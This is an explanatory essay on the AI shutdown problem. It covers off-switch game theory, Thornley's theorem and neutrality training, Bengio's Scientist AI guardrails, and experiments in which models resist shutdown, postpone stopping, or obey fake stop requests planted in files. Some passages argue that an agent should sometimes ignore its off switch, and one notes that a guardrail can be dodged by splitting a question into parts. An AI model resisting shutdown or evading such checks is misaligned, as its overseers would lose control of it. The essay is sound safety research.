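Waiting is best because the person will switch the robot off only if the act would do harm, so a shutdown is evidence that the act would have been a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could turn out either good or bad.

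The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and human error can reverse it. In the same example, with different levels of confidence that the act is worth +10:

| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Act at once | Wait for someone who is never wrong | Wait for someone who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

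A robot that is 60% confident should wait even for someone who makes mistakes, but at 95% it should act without waiting. In this example, the robot should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for someone who is never wrong, and does worse by waiting for anyone else.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that a robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red button. They also give a general formula for a robot whose estimate of the act's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

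advantage of waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how much more likely the person is to allow the act as its value rises, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and the person's decisions depend closely on what is good for them, but not when the robot expects a lot to be at stake and thinks the person will often overrule it for no good reason.

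Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve this, because a robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants makes worse choices, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot can learn about its goal only from the person at the switch. They acknowledge that if it had other ways to learn, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

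*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when people reason imperfectly. The robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

The person may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI with private information should sometimes avoid shutdown even if it shares the goal of a perfectly rational person. For example, the hospital agent might know that stopping halfway would scramble the records, while the administrator sees only a job that has run too long. Surprisingly, Garber and colleagues also find that letting the AI and the person exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less often.

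### Neth's objection

The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a small chance of error can overturn the result. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because 90% of the time she wants the hotel, and it is then worth 45 on average. But if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer doesn't reflect what she wants, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, Rob should book without asking.

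Neth points out that deferring is different from learning. Rob would never lose by listening to Alice if it could then decide for itself. But it might listen to her refusal, conclude that she didn't mean it and book the hotel anyway. Some agents, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst case, may even prefer not to ask because the answer might mislead them.

One reply is that Rob is right not to ask when it has good reason to be confident. Neth agrees, provided that Rob's starting beliefs about Alice are sensible. But the off-switch game was meant to avoid having to specify what people want, and specifying the right starting beliefs about what they want may be just as hard. Neth gives the example of a machine that is confident in its plan to stop climate change, though the plan would also turn the sky permanently orange. If its confidence is misplaced, it will go ahead without asking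 when people most need to stop it.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) analyzes cases in which an AI has learned the wrong goal and can avoid the situation in which a person could order it to shut down. In one case, it avoids the situation because it knows that people sometimes give the order by mistake. In others, it avoids the situation if doing so brings a trivial reward, but not if doing so carries a trivial penalty.

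Neth's objection shows that deference is not guaranteed, but an uncertain robot may still defer much more often than one with a fixed goal. How often it defers depends on how well its confidence matches its real chance of being right. This makes its deference hard to rely on, since the agents that people most need to stop may be confident and wrong.

### Thornley's theorem

The off-switch game is about an agent whose goal is to give people what they want. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers agents with almost any goals. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

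In Thornley's model, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent values staying on at 6 and being off at 5. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 30% chance that someone will press it. Trying to prevent this lowers the chance to 10%, and trying to get the button pressed raises it to 90%.

- Leave the button alone: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7
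- Prevent the pressing: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9
- Cause the pressing: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1

The agent should try to prevent the button press. If it valued being off at 7, it would do best to cause the press. It would have a reason to interfere unless it valued both outcomes at exactly 6.

Thornley proves that this pattern doesn't require an agent to maximise expected value. An agent that prefers what it would do with the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers to be off will try to cause it, as long as six assumptions hold:

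1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of the prospect it likes better.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care about shifting probability from one to the other.
5. It plans ahead by predicting what it will choose later.
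6. It doesn't care about interfering with the button in itself, only about what happens as a result.

Two further theorems suggest that useful agents will often be in this position. An agent that notices enough differences between outcomes to be useful will usually prefer either staying on or being off, because any small improvement to one of them breaks a tie. An agent patient enough to be useful will also give something up now to influence the shutdown button later, and it will give up more the more patient it is. This is a problem for Boudry's suggestion that an AI should be indifferent to shutdown, a condition Thornley calls a knife edge.

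### Thorstad's dog

Thorstad accepts the first five assumptions for the sake of argument and disputes the last. He argues that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, and that being asked can change the preference. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something foul on a walk and would rather eat it than not. When Thorstad asks him to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it, and does.

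A request to stop can change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game, especially if the person can say how serious the danger is. It also means that carrying on would go against what someone has asked. An agent that cares about people's wishes might see nothing wrong with covering a button nobody has mentioned, but object to covering it after someone has asked to use it, and for that agent the sixth assumption is false.

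Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that this difficulty matters only if, without that training, the agent would care so little about people's wishes that it would ignore an urgent warning. He compares the agent to his dog, which often disobeys him but which he doesn't expect to eat him.

The reply is convincing if an agent has some respect for people and has already received the request, but it is less helpful before then. An agent that expects a shutdown order may arrange not to receive it. Thorstad's own account of the problem includes this case, since he wants agents not to prevent requests to shut down. The agent would therefore have to care about requests that nobody has made yet. Thorstad is mainly concerned with shutdowns that would avert an existential catastrophe, where a decent agent's reasons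 to stop are strongest. An agent has much weaker reasons to stop when a hospital administrator closes an account to save money.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley hopes to avoid relying on an exact balance by giving an agent no preference about how long it runs, which is different from valuing long and short runs equally. In his ice cream example, he chooses at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, although he always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. If he valued pistachio and mint exactly equally, he would always choose mint with chips over pistachio.

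"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses at random. Thornley wants an agent to have ordinary preferences between runs that end at the same time, and none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad the runs are. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

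From POST and some other conditions, he proves that the agent won't give anything up to change how likely it is to stop at any given time. Suppose an agent is summarising a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when its summary would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when its summary would score 9. By spending time on a script to manage how long it runs, it could raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but the scores would fall to 1 and 7. Its expected score would still rise from 5.10 to 5.50. A neutral agent wouldn't write the script, because its summary would be worse whether the shutdown came early or late. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that they can't affect when they will die.

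This safeguard is meant to work even if the agent's other goals are wrong. An agent that cared only about paperclips would still refuse to give up paperclips in either run to delay its shutdown. But neutrality rules out interference only when the agent would have to give something up. In Russell's version of the coffee example, the robot can disable its off switch without giving anything up, so a neutral robot might do so. Neutrality also allows actions that help with the task and happen to make shutdown less likely. If taking over a second server would improve an agent's work however long it ran, a neutral agent would have a reason to take it. The design is therefore aimed at resistance to shutdown and does much less to prevent an agent from gathering resources.

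Omohundro expects that an AI able to rewrite itself will remove any preferences that others could exploit. An agent with gaps in its preferences might be exploitable, because it might accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call sticking to the plan in this way irrational, but Thornley's argument only requires that it be possible.

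### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in grids no larger than five squares by five. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. In one grid, the agent normally has two moves, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on the button, it gets a third move and can reach a coin worth 4. With an ordinary reward, it would learn to press the button every time.

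They instead have the agent play each grid 32 times, with no memory of earlier rounds, and reduce the reward for a length it has chosen too often. In round i, the reward for a coin worth c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose that length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. Dividing by m removes the advantage of the longer run. Suppose that in the first ten rounds the agent chose the short run eight times and the long run twice. In the eleventh round, the short run's coin earns 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the long run's coin earns 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37. Since the agent can't remember which length it has overused, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

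*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) had already tested the method on simple agents in a single grid. The 2026 agents faced grids they had never seen. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing between two lengths with equal probability, agents with the ordinary reward scored 0. Those trained to be neutral scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. They also collected 74% of what was available in runs of the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents.

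An October 2026 update to *Towards shutdownable agents* also reports results for four language models. These replace earlier results that partly reflected the order in which the options appeared. The models learned from written choices about when to shut down and how good their work should be. The researchers then offered them gambles like the one about the legal summary. The table shows the share of answers in which a model gave something up to influence its shutdown, first on the main test and then on one where doing so raised the expected score only slightly.

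| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, neutral training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, neutral training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training changed how the models made a kind of choice it hadn't included, and further tests suggest that it did more than make their answers random. But the models still paid about two thirds of the time or more on the main test. They also paid more often when the gain was larger, whereas a fully neutral agent would refuse however much it stood to gain. The tests used multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns, and the researchers plan to test agents that operate computers.

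### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. He compares them to someone who doesn't pay tax because they reason that they will be better off not paying, whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores how its choices affect how long it will run.

In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, a neutral agent that chooses short and long runs with equal probability collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 4. If the coin in the long run were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 instead of 100. The 74% figure leaves out this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say that rewarding the total would teach agents to prefer longer runs.

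Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful, because people can decide how long an agent runs and it will do its best in whatever time it has. But some usefulness would be lost. A good agent moving hospital records might spend a few minutes asking the administrator for one more night. A neutral agent wouldn't ask if those minutes would make the work slightly worse no matter when it stopped. This loss is hard to avoid, because the preference that leads an agent to ask for another night can also lead it to change the permissions. Thorstad doubts that the loss is worth accepting without better evidence that agents would resist shutdown when it mattered. It may be worth accepting as a precaution for an agent that could do serious damage.

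### What each design requires of training

Developers can't type a goal into a language model as they could into the coffee robot. They have to train the model and hope that it learns the right one. They may reward the wrong behavior, or the model may learn the wrong lesson from its rewards. Thornley also points out that nobody can reliably check what an agent has learned, and that the agent may begin to work against its developers during training.

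To give an agent Boudry's conditional goals, developers would have to order it to stop during tasks it could still finish, in situations where it could evade the order, and reward it for stopping. They would also have to catch almost every evasion, because any they missed would earn the reward for finishing the task. Thorstad's answer also depends on training, since an agent has to learn that a request to stop matters even in unfamiliar situations. He supports giving agents more experience of such requests.

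An agent that defers because it is uncertain needs a realistic estimate of how often it is wrong and how often people are. Training would have to keep both estimates realistic as the agent improves. Even an agent that knows exactly how confident it should be will have less reason to defer as it learns more about what people want.

To train an agent to be neutral, developers would need tasks in which it can visibly change how long it runs, for example by asking for more time or stopping early. They would have to repeat each task many times without letting the agent remember its earlier choices. A reward for neutrality is easier to get right than one for obedience, because developers can measure the length of a run without deciding whether the agent manipulated anyone. Thornley expects a rule this simple to carry over to new situations better than a complicated one. Nobody has tested this directly,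 and Cullen and colleagues plan to compare neutrality with other safeguards in situations unlike the training.

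## AI systems built without goals

Deadlines, penalties and neutrality are all attempts to make an agent's goal safer. Yoshua Bengio, who summarised both sides of the 2019 debate, now wants developers to build very capable systems that have no goals and predict what will happen without preferring any outcome. He accepts instrumental convergence in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a blog post from September 2026.

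Unlike Zador and LeCun, Bengio thinks ordinary goals are dangerous. He also worries that two stages of training give AI systems goals that nobody chose. Language models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals of their own. Reinforcement learning then rewards the models for whatever human raters approve of, without specifying what that is.

### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an earlier proposal of this kind in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He distinguished tools from agents. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent then carries it out, while a tool shows its results to a person. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds a good route for the user to drive.

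A tool like Google Maps already ranks the outcomes of a task. It compares routes to a destination the user typed in by a standard its designers chose, such as travel time. It has evaluative capacity in this sense, but it can't act on the ranking. This is safe as long as the person understands what the tool recommends. A driver can see that a route includes a ferry, but a hospital administrator who approves 3,000 lines of code for moving records may have no idea what the code contains.

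In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposes dividing work among many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, including services that develop other services. One service might design a bridge and another might check the design. People could then have very capable AI without building a single agent that pursues long-range goals across the whole job.

The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the people who build and use AI tools would turn them into agents. The "want" in the title refers to the pressure on these people to do so. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, so a company that uses agents will outpace one that uses tools. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and how long to work on a problem.

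Events have mostly proved him right. Companies first sold language models as chatbots, then ran them in loops to do whole jobs. Bengio concedes in an interview with 80,000 Hours that there is demand for agents around the world, and he has changed his plans accordingly.

### What Scientist AI would predict

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. The central part of Scientist AI is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a given statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might give a probability of 5% to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

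Language models also compute probabilities, but they are probabilities of words. If people often call a product safe, a model is likely to continue a sentence about it in the same way, whether or not it is safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a different procedure:

1. Software labels the training data. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date.
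2. The Predictor learns to explain these records. Whenever somebody has claimed X, the possible explanations must include "X is true", so the Predictor has to give that a probability as well.
3. The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that results from starting with a broad set of hypotheses and updating them on all the data.
4. Users can then ask whether X is true, rather than what a person would say about X.

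*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose the product initially has a 50% chance of being safe, and the company would always call a safe product safe but would also call an unsafe one safe 80% of the time. The company's statement then raises the probability only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. If the product also passes a test that 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones pass, the probability rises to about 92%. The Predictor is meant to distinguish weak evidence from strong evidence in this way across everything people have written.

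The labels are also supposed to keep the Predictor from picking up human motives. If a novel contains a robot that begs for its life, the training data records that a novelist wrote the scene. The Predictor should learn why novelists write such scenes, but its training never rewards it for begging.

The idea is attractive, but Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve without giving a finished method. Outside mathematics and science, most of the data are things people said, so the Predictor would have few confirmed facts to learn from about what people want or intend. Bengio and colleagues assume it will generalise correctly to such questions, and say this needs testing.

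### Why its answers should not depend on their effects

An accurate forecaster can still be dangerous if it can influence what it forecasts. LawZero imagines a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result. He could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. If developers rewarded a Predictor whenever its published forecasts came true, it might likewise learn to bring about what it forecasts.

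Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be "consequence-invariant". The Predictor learns only from a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after its release can be used to judge it. Developers may not train it by reinforcement learning on real-world results, or choose between versions by comparing their errors after release. They may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

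A company would find this rule hard to follow, because companies normally keep whichever version of a system their customers prefer. Even if each training run used fixed data, choosing versions this way would favour predictions whose effects pleased customers.

The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which introduced Scientist AI, had said the system would have no situational awareness. The newer argument allows the Predictor to model its own influence but depends on training that never gives it a reason to use that influence. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares the Predictor to the laws of physics, which let us predict what will happen to us but have no preference about it.

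Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To find R, we group all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training target, then work out what fraction of each group would be dangerous if the networks were random. R is the largest of these fractions. C is the most that training could multiply the dangerous fraction within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

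They expect R to be tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm many times, in a coordinated way. In his 2025 talk, Bengio compares this to winning at Go by luck. If one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 such moves, a random player has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of finding them all.

It is harder to be confident about C. Training might favour dangerous Predictors over harmless ones that fit the data equally well, just as it favoured one of the many goals that fitted the CoinRun levels. Bengio and colleagues argue that it won't favour them by much, because nothing in the training signal rewards harm. That is a good reason to expect C to be smaller than for an agent rewarded for results, but it doesn't give a value for C. Like Krakovna and Kramar's count of goals, a count of Predictors can't show which ones training will favour.

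The theorem is also limited to harm from goals hidden in the Predictor. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or any agent that somebody builds around the Predictor.

Nobody has yet shown that a Predictor trained this way can match a leading language model. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany.

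### The Predictor as a guardrail

LawZero plans to use the Predictor first to check what other AI systems are about to do. Bengio (2025) points out in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that forecasting whether an action will hurt someone doesn't require a goal. He compares an agent used as a monitor to a prison guard who might be deceptive.

The Predictor's own answers would go through the same check. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the probability at 55%. Before releasing this figure, other software queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if the user sees it and if the user doesn't. The first probability is 30%, which is far too high, so the software returns no prediction.

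The check compares the odds of harm with and without an answer. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The designers make the value judgments by choosing which harms count and how large an increase is acceptable. A user might get around the check by splitting a question into parts that each add only a little risk. The theorem by Bengio and colleagues does not cover adversarial questions.

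A guardrail also costs money. Bengio agreed with his 80,000 Hours interviewer that training a guardrail model as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double the computing cost, though he thinks a model that specialises in predicting harm could be smaller.

### Bengio and LeCun in 2026

Bengio presented his view at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, and LeCun publicly disagreed. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces LeCun's reply. By LeCun's account, Bengio said that AI should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give it drives and desires, and that developers should model it on idealised human scientists. LeCun answered, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective."

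They agree that language models are intrinsically unsafe. LeCun says this is because the models have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wants systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within safety guardrails they cannot break. LeCun (2024) had already presented this approach in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, as a way to make AI "steerable and safe".

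LeCun's claim about usefulness is too strong if an "objective" means a goal that the finished system pursues. A weather model is useful although it has no goal concerning the weather. Its developers gave it a training objective, which was to reduce its errors. People use its forecasts to decide whether to take an umbrella. Bengio's Predictor has an objective in the same sense as the weather model. LeCun's claim is more plausible for systems that act, since something has to determine which action they take.

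But LeCun's own proposal is open to Russell's objection to machines with fixed goals, so its safety depends on the guardrails. Engineers could at least read the goal and guardrails in his design directly, whereas they have to infer a language model's goals from its behaviour.

Bengio's plan for agents is closer to LeCun's proposal. He told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agent that uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. Like LeCun's system, this agent would have explicit goals and guardrails. But Bengio wants the forecasts used to judge its plans to come from a part that has no goals, so that people can trust them.

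### Where a predictor becomes an agent

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) says that agency depends on a system's intelligence, its goal-directedness and what it can do, and that each is a matter of degree. LawZero hopes to increase intelligence while limiting goal-directedness and what the system can do. Whether this works depends on what people connect to the Predictor.

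Suppose the administrator's colleague asks a Predictor how to finish moving the hospital's records before the account closes. For each of four actions, the Predictor estimates the chance of completing the transfer and the chance of completing it without overriding the administrator.

| Action | Complete transfer | Complete transfer, administrator not overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Work faster | 30% | 30% |
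| Leave notes for a successor | 50% | 50% |
| Ask for another night | 70% | 70% |
| Change the permissions | 95% | 0% |

A person who reads the middle column will probably ask for another night, but a program that takes the action with the highest number in that column will change the permissions. The Predictor's estimates are the same in both cases and may all be honest. The evaluation comes from the colleague, who asked about a complete transfer, and from the programmer, who told the software to pick the highest number. Neither wanted the system to resist the administrator.

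Instrumental convergence can therefore return as soon as software selects actions by their predicted results. If the program selected by the right-hand column, as Bengio proposes, it would ask for another night, but only because somebody had thought to mention the administrator. Bengio replies that harm doesn't need a formula, because people can ask about it in ordinary language. He expects the Predictor to be less certain if the question is ambiguous, and the system can then reject the action. This would help with vague questions about harm, but it wouldn't help with a harm that nobody asked about.

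When someone asks for a plan without listing any actions, the system must propose them. LawZero wants a generator to do this and a neutral estimator to evaluate its proposals. A proposal isn't dangerous in itself, but a long plan may contain steps whose purpose nobody understands, and it can still take effect if a person carries it out.

A system run in a loop with tools no longer needs a person to carry out its plans. *AI Safety* describes software that proposes a patch for a computer system while the Predictor forecasts the patch's consequences. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, but the loop can store the goal, the job's history and the remaining tasks. The Predictor forecasts how a shutdown would affect the job, and the tools provide a way to prevent the shutdown. The whole system therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, even though none of these parts does,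 if the downside of resisting is small enough and the system's safety goal doesn't rule it out.

Even so, this design has an advantage over training an agent in the usual way, because the goal is in code that people can read and delete. They don't have to guess what training has instilled. The advantage is greatest when the loop is simple. If developers train a separate system to choose the actions, it may acquire goals they can't read and learn to exploit the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. An agent that searches through 10,000 harmful actions will find about ten it approves.

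Bengio recognises this danger. He wants developers to put the agent and the guardrail in one network and train the agent to avoid areas where the guardrail is uncertain. He says the same mathematics can guarantee that such an agent is safe. The July 2026 version of his paper with colleagues doesn't establish this, because it leaves agents built on the Predictor to other work.

A predictor can also become an agent through its training, without any tools, if its answers affect what people ask next. Suppose it can answer a question in two ways. The better answer is right 80% of the time and leads people to ask a hard question, which the predictor gets right 60% of the time. The worse answer is right 70% of the time and leads people to ask an easy question, which the predictor gets right 95% of the time.

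- Better answer first: 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40 correct answers on average
- Worse answer first: 0.70 + 0.95 = 1.65 correct answers on average

The predictor should learn to give the better answer if developers score each answer separately against a fixed record. If they score the whole conversation instead, it should learn to give the worse answer, which steers people towards the easy question. The developers are then evaluating future events, although they only wanted accuracy. For this reason, Bengio warned in his 2025 talk against rewarding a predictor for reducing its future errors, which it could do by influencing its engineers to give it more computing power.

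Even for a predictor with the right training, accuracy doesn't always determine which forecast to give. If the predictor announces that a bank has a 90% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it announces a 2% chance, they may leave their money in, and the bank may survive. Either forecast could be accurate once people have heard it. Bengio and colleagues give the choice between such forecasts to the surrounding software, which must use explicit criteria that people can audit. A rule that favours the bank's survival would be sensible, but it expresses a preference about the world that a person has to supply.

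### Whether most minds maximise anything

The post *Against Instrumental Convergence* argues that the danger is small even without a design like Bengio's, because most possible minds don't maximise anything. If we searched at random for a program that could run a paperclip factory, we would probably find one that ran it just well enough to pass our test. When it had nothing left to do, it might shut down or do something unrelated to paperclips.

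Economists can describe any consistent pattern of choices as maximising some quantity. According to the post, such a description of a program's choices may be as complicated as the program itself, so it doesn't show that the program has a simple goal such as making paperclips. This is correct, and it supports Bengio's view that a system can be very intelligent without pursuing an outcome.

It is much less informative about the systems that companies build. As commenters on the post replied, people choose programs to achieve things, and reasoning backwards from a desired result to the steps that would produce it is useful for most difficult jobs. Developers also keep training after a program passes a test, to get higher scores, and drop the program that does the bare minimum.

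The post's best example is AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Suppose a random change during training had made it try to get more computing power. This would not have helped it win any of its simulated games, so training would probably have discarded the change. The result could be different for an agent trained on long software jobs, because more computing time might help it finish them.

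## Tests of whether models resist being shut down

Arguments about goals and training can establish that a model might have a reason to resist being switched off, but experiments are needed to find out whether real models do resist. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by telling models, usually partway through a task, that they are about to be shut down or replaced. These experiments measure shutdown resistance, meaning any behaviour, whatever its cause, that prevents or delays a shutdown.

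The reason a model resists shutdown matters. Suppose the agent moving hospital records is ordered to stop and keeps working. It may be trying to finish the transfer, as Omohundro and Russell would predict. It may have misread the order, perhaps as a deadline. It may be imitating the human stories it learned from, in which threatened computers fight back. Or it may have acquired a lasting preference to survive during training, which would be a self-expansion drive that nobody intended.

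| Explanation | When resistance should appear | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | Work is unfinished and nobody else will do it | Completing or cancelling the work, or a rule that outweighs it |
| Misreading instructions | Instructions are vague or conflict | Saying which instruction comes first |
| Imitating stories | The scene resembles fiction about threatened machines | A duller scene, or training on different stories |
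| Standing preference to survive | The model's own future is at stake, whatever the task | Only something the model values more |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, and some tests can't separate them. For example, telling a model clearly which instruction takes priority would end resistance caused by misreading the instructions, but it could also outweigh the model's reason to finish its work.

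### Unfinished work and unclear instructions

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would switch it off. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

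Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete the problems, and nothing suggested that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt them. It is more surprising that telling the models to allow the shutdown didn't always work. When the user's message included this instruction, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that the models should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with their work left Grok 4's resistance at 67%. It fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

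Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini that allowing the shutdown had priority, and that the way to allow it was to keep asking for the next problem. All three then complied every time. They still complied when told that the shutdown would wipe them so that a more capable system could replace them. Even without any clarification, they complied when the shutdown order came after they had submitted their answers.

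A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot Impact repeated part of this work with o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with the original instructions, compared with the 23% that Schlatter and colleagues had found. It resisted in none of 100 runs with the clarified instructions, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

These results are evidence against a strong preference to survive in the three models, because a threat to wipe them should have brought it out. But they don't show that misreading was the whole cause, because the clarified instructions both removed an ambiguity and gave the models a rule that ranked above finishing the problems. A penalty can stop the one-cup coffee robot from touching its switch in much the same way.

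All these models are now out of date. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer ones, using records of agents doing 150 software tasks or work sessions. They cut each record off at ten different points and, at each point, tried six different requests to stop, one at a time, which made 63,000 tests across the seven models. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

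The models mostly stopped when asked, failing to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the highest rate, in which models do jobs by typing commands. It also shows results for requests made in plain text that the model couldn't verify. For the last column, Biyani and colleagues hid 32 fake requests in files and search results that the agents read as they worked. The correct response to these was to keep working.

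| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no check | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

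A model that ignores an unsigned shutdown request may be guarding against a trick. Claude Fable 5 seems to have done this, since it ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it couldn't verify and none of those it could. A low rate of resistance is also less impressive if the model will stop for anyone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone. Earlier tests gave models no way to verify who was asking, so some of the resistance they found may have been caution.

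Doubt about the source of the request doesn't explain all the failures to stop. In the developers' sessions, 61% of them came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and then postponed the shutdown, saying its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Depending on the set of tasks, 12% to 26% of the noncompliant responses cited the task's importance, and another 5% to 14% said the work was nearly done. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, and on one benchmark about half of the noncompliant responses gave no reason.

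Comparing differently worded requests gives some evidence about why models resist that doesn't depend on what they say about themselves. In all three sets, when a signature check was available, agents resisted least if the request said that their task had been cancelled and that nobody would use their changes. This is what we should expect if models resist in order to finish their tasks, because cancelling a task removes the reason to finish it. Some resistance also came from misreading the request. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was nearly spent, it tried to apply its fix faster.

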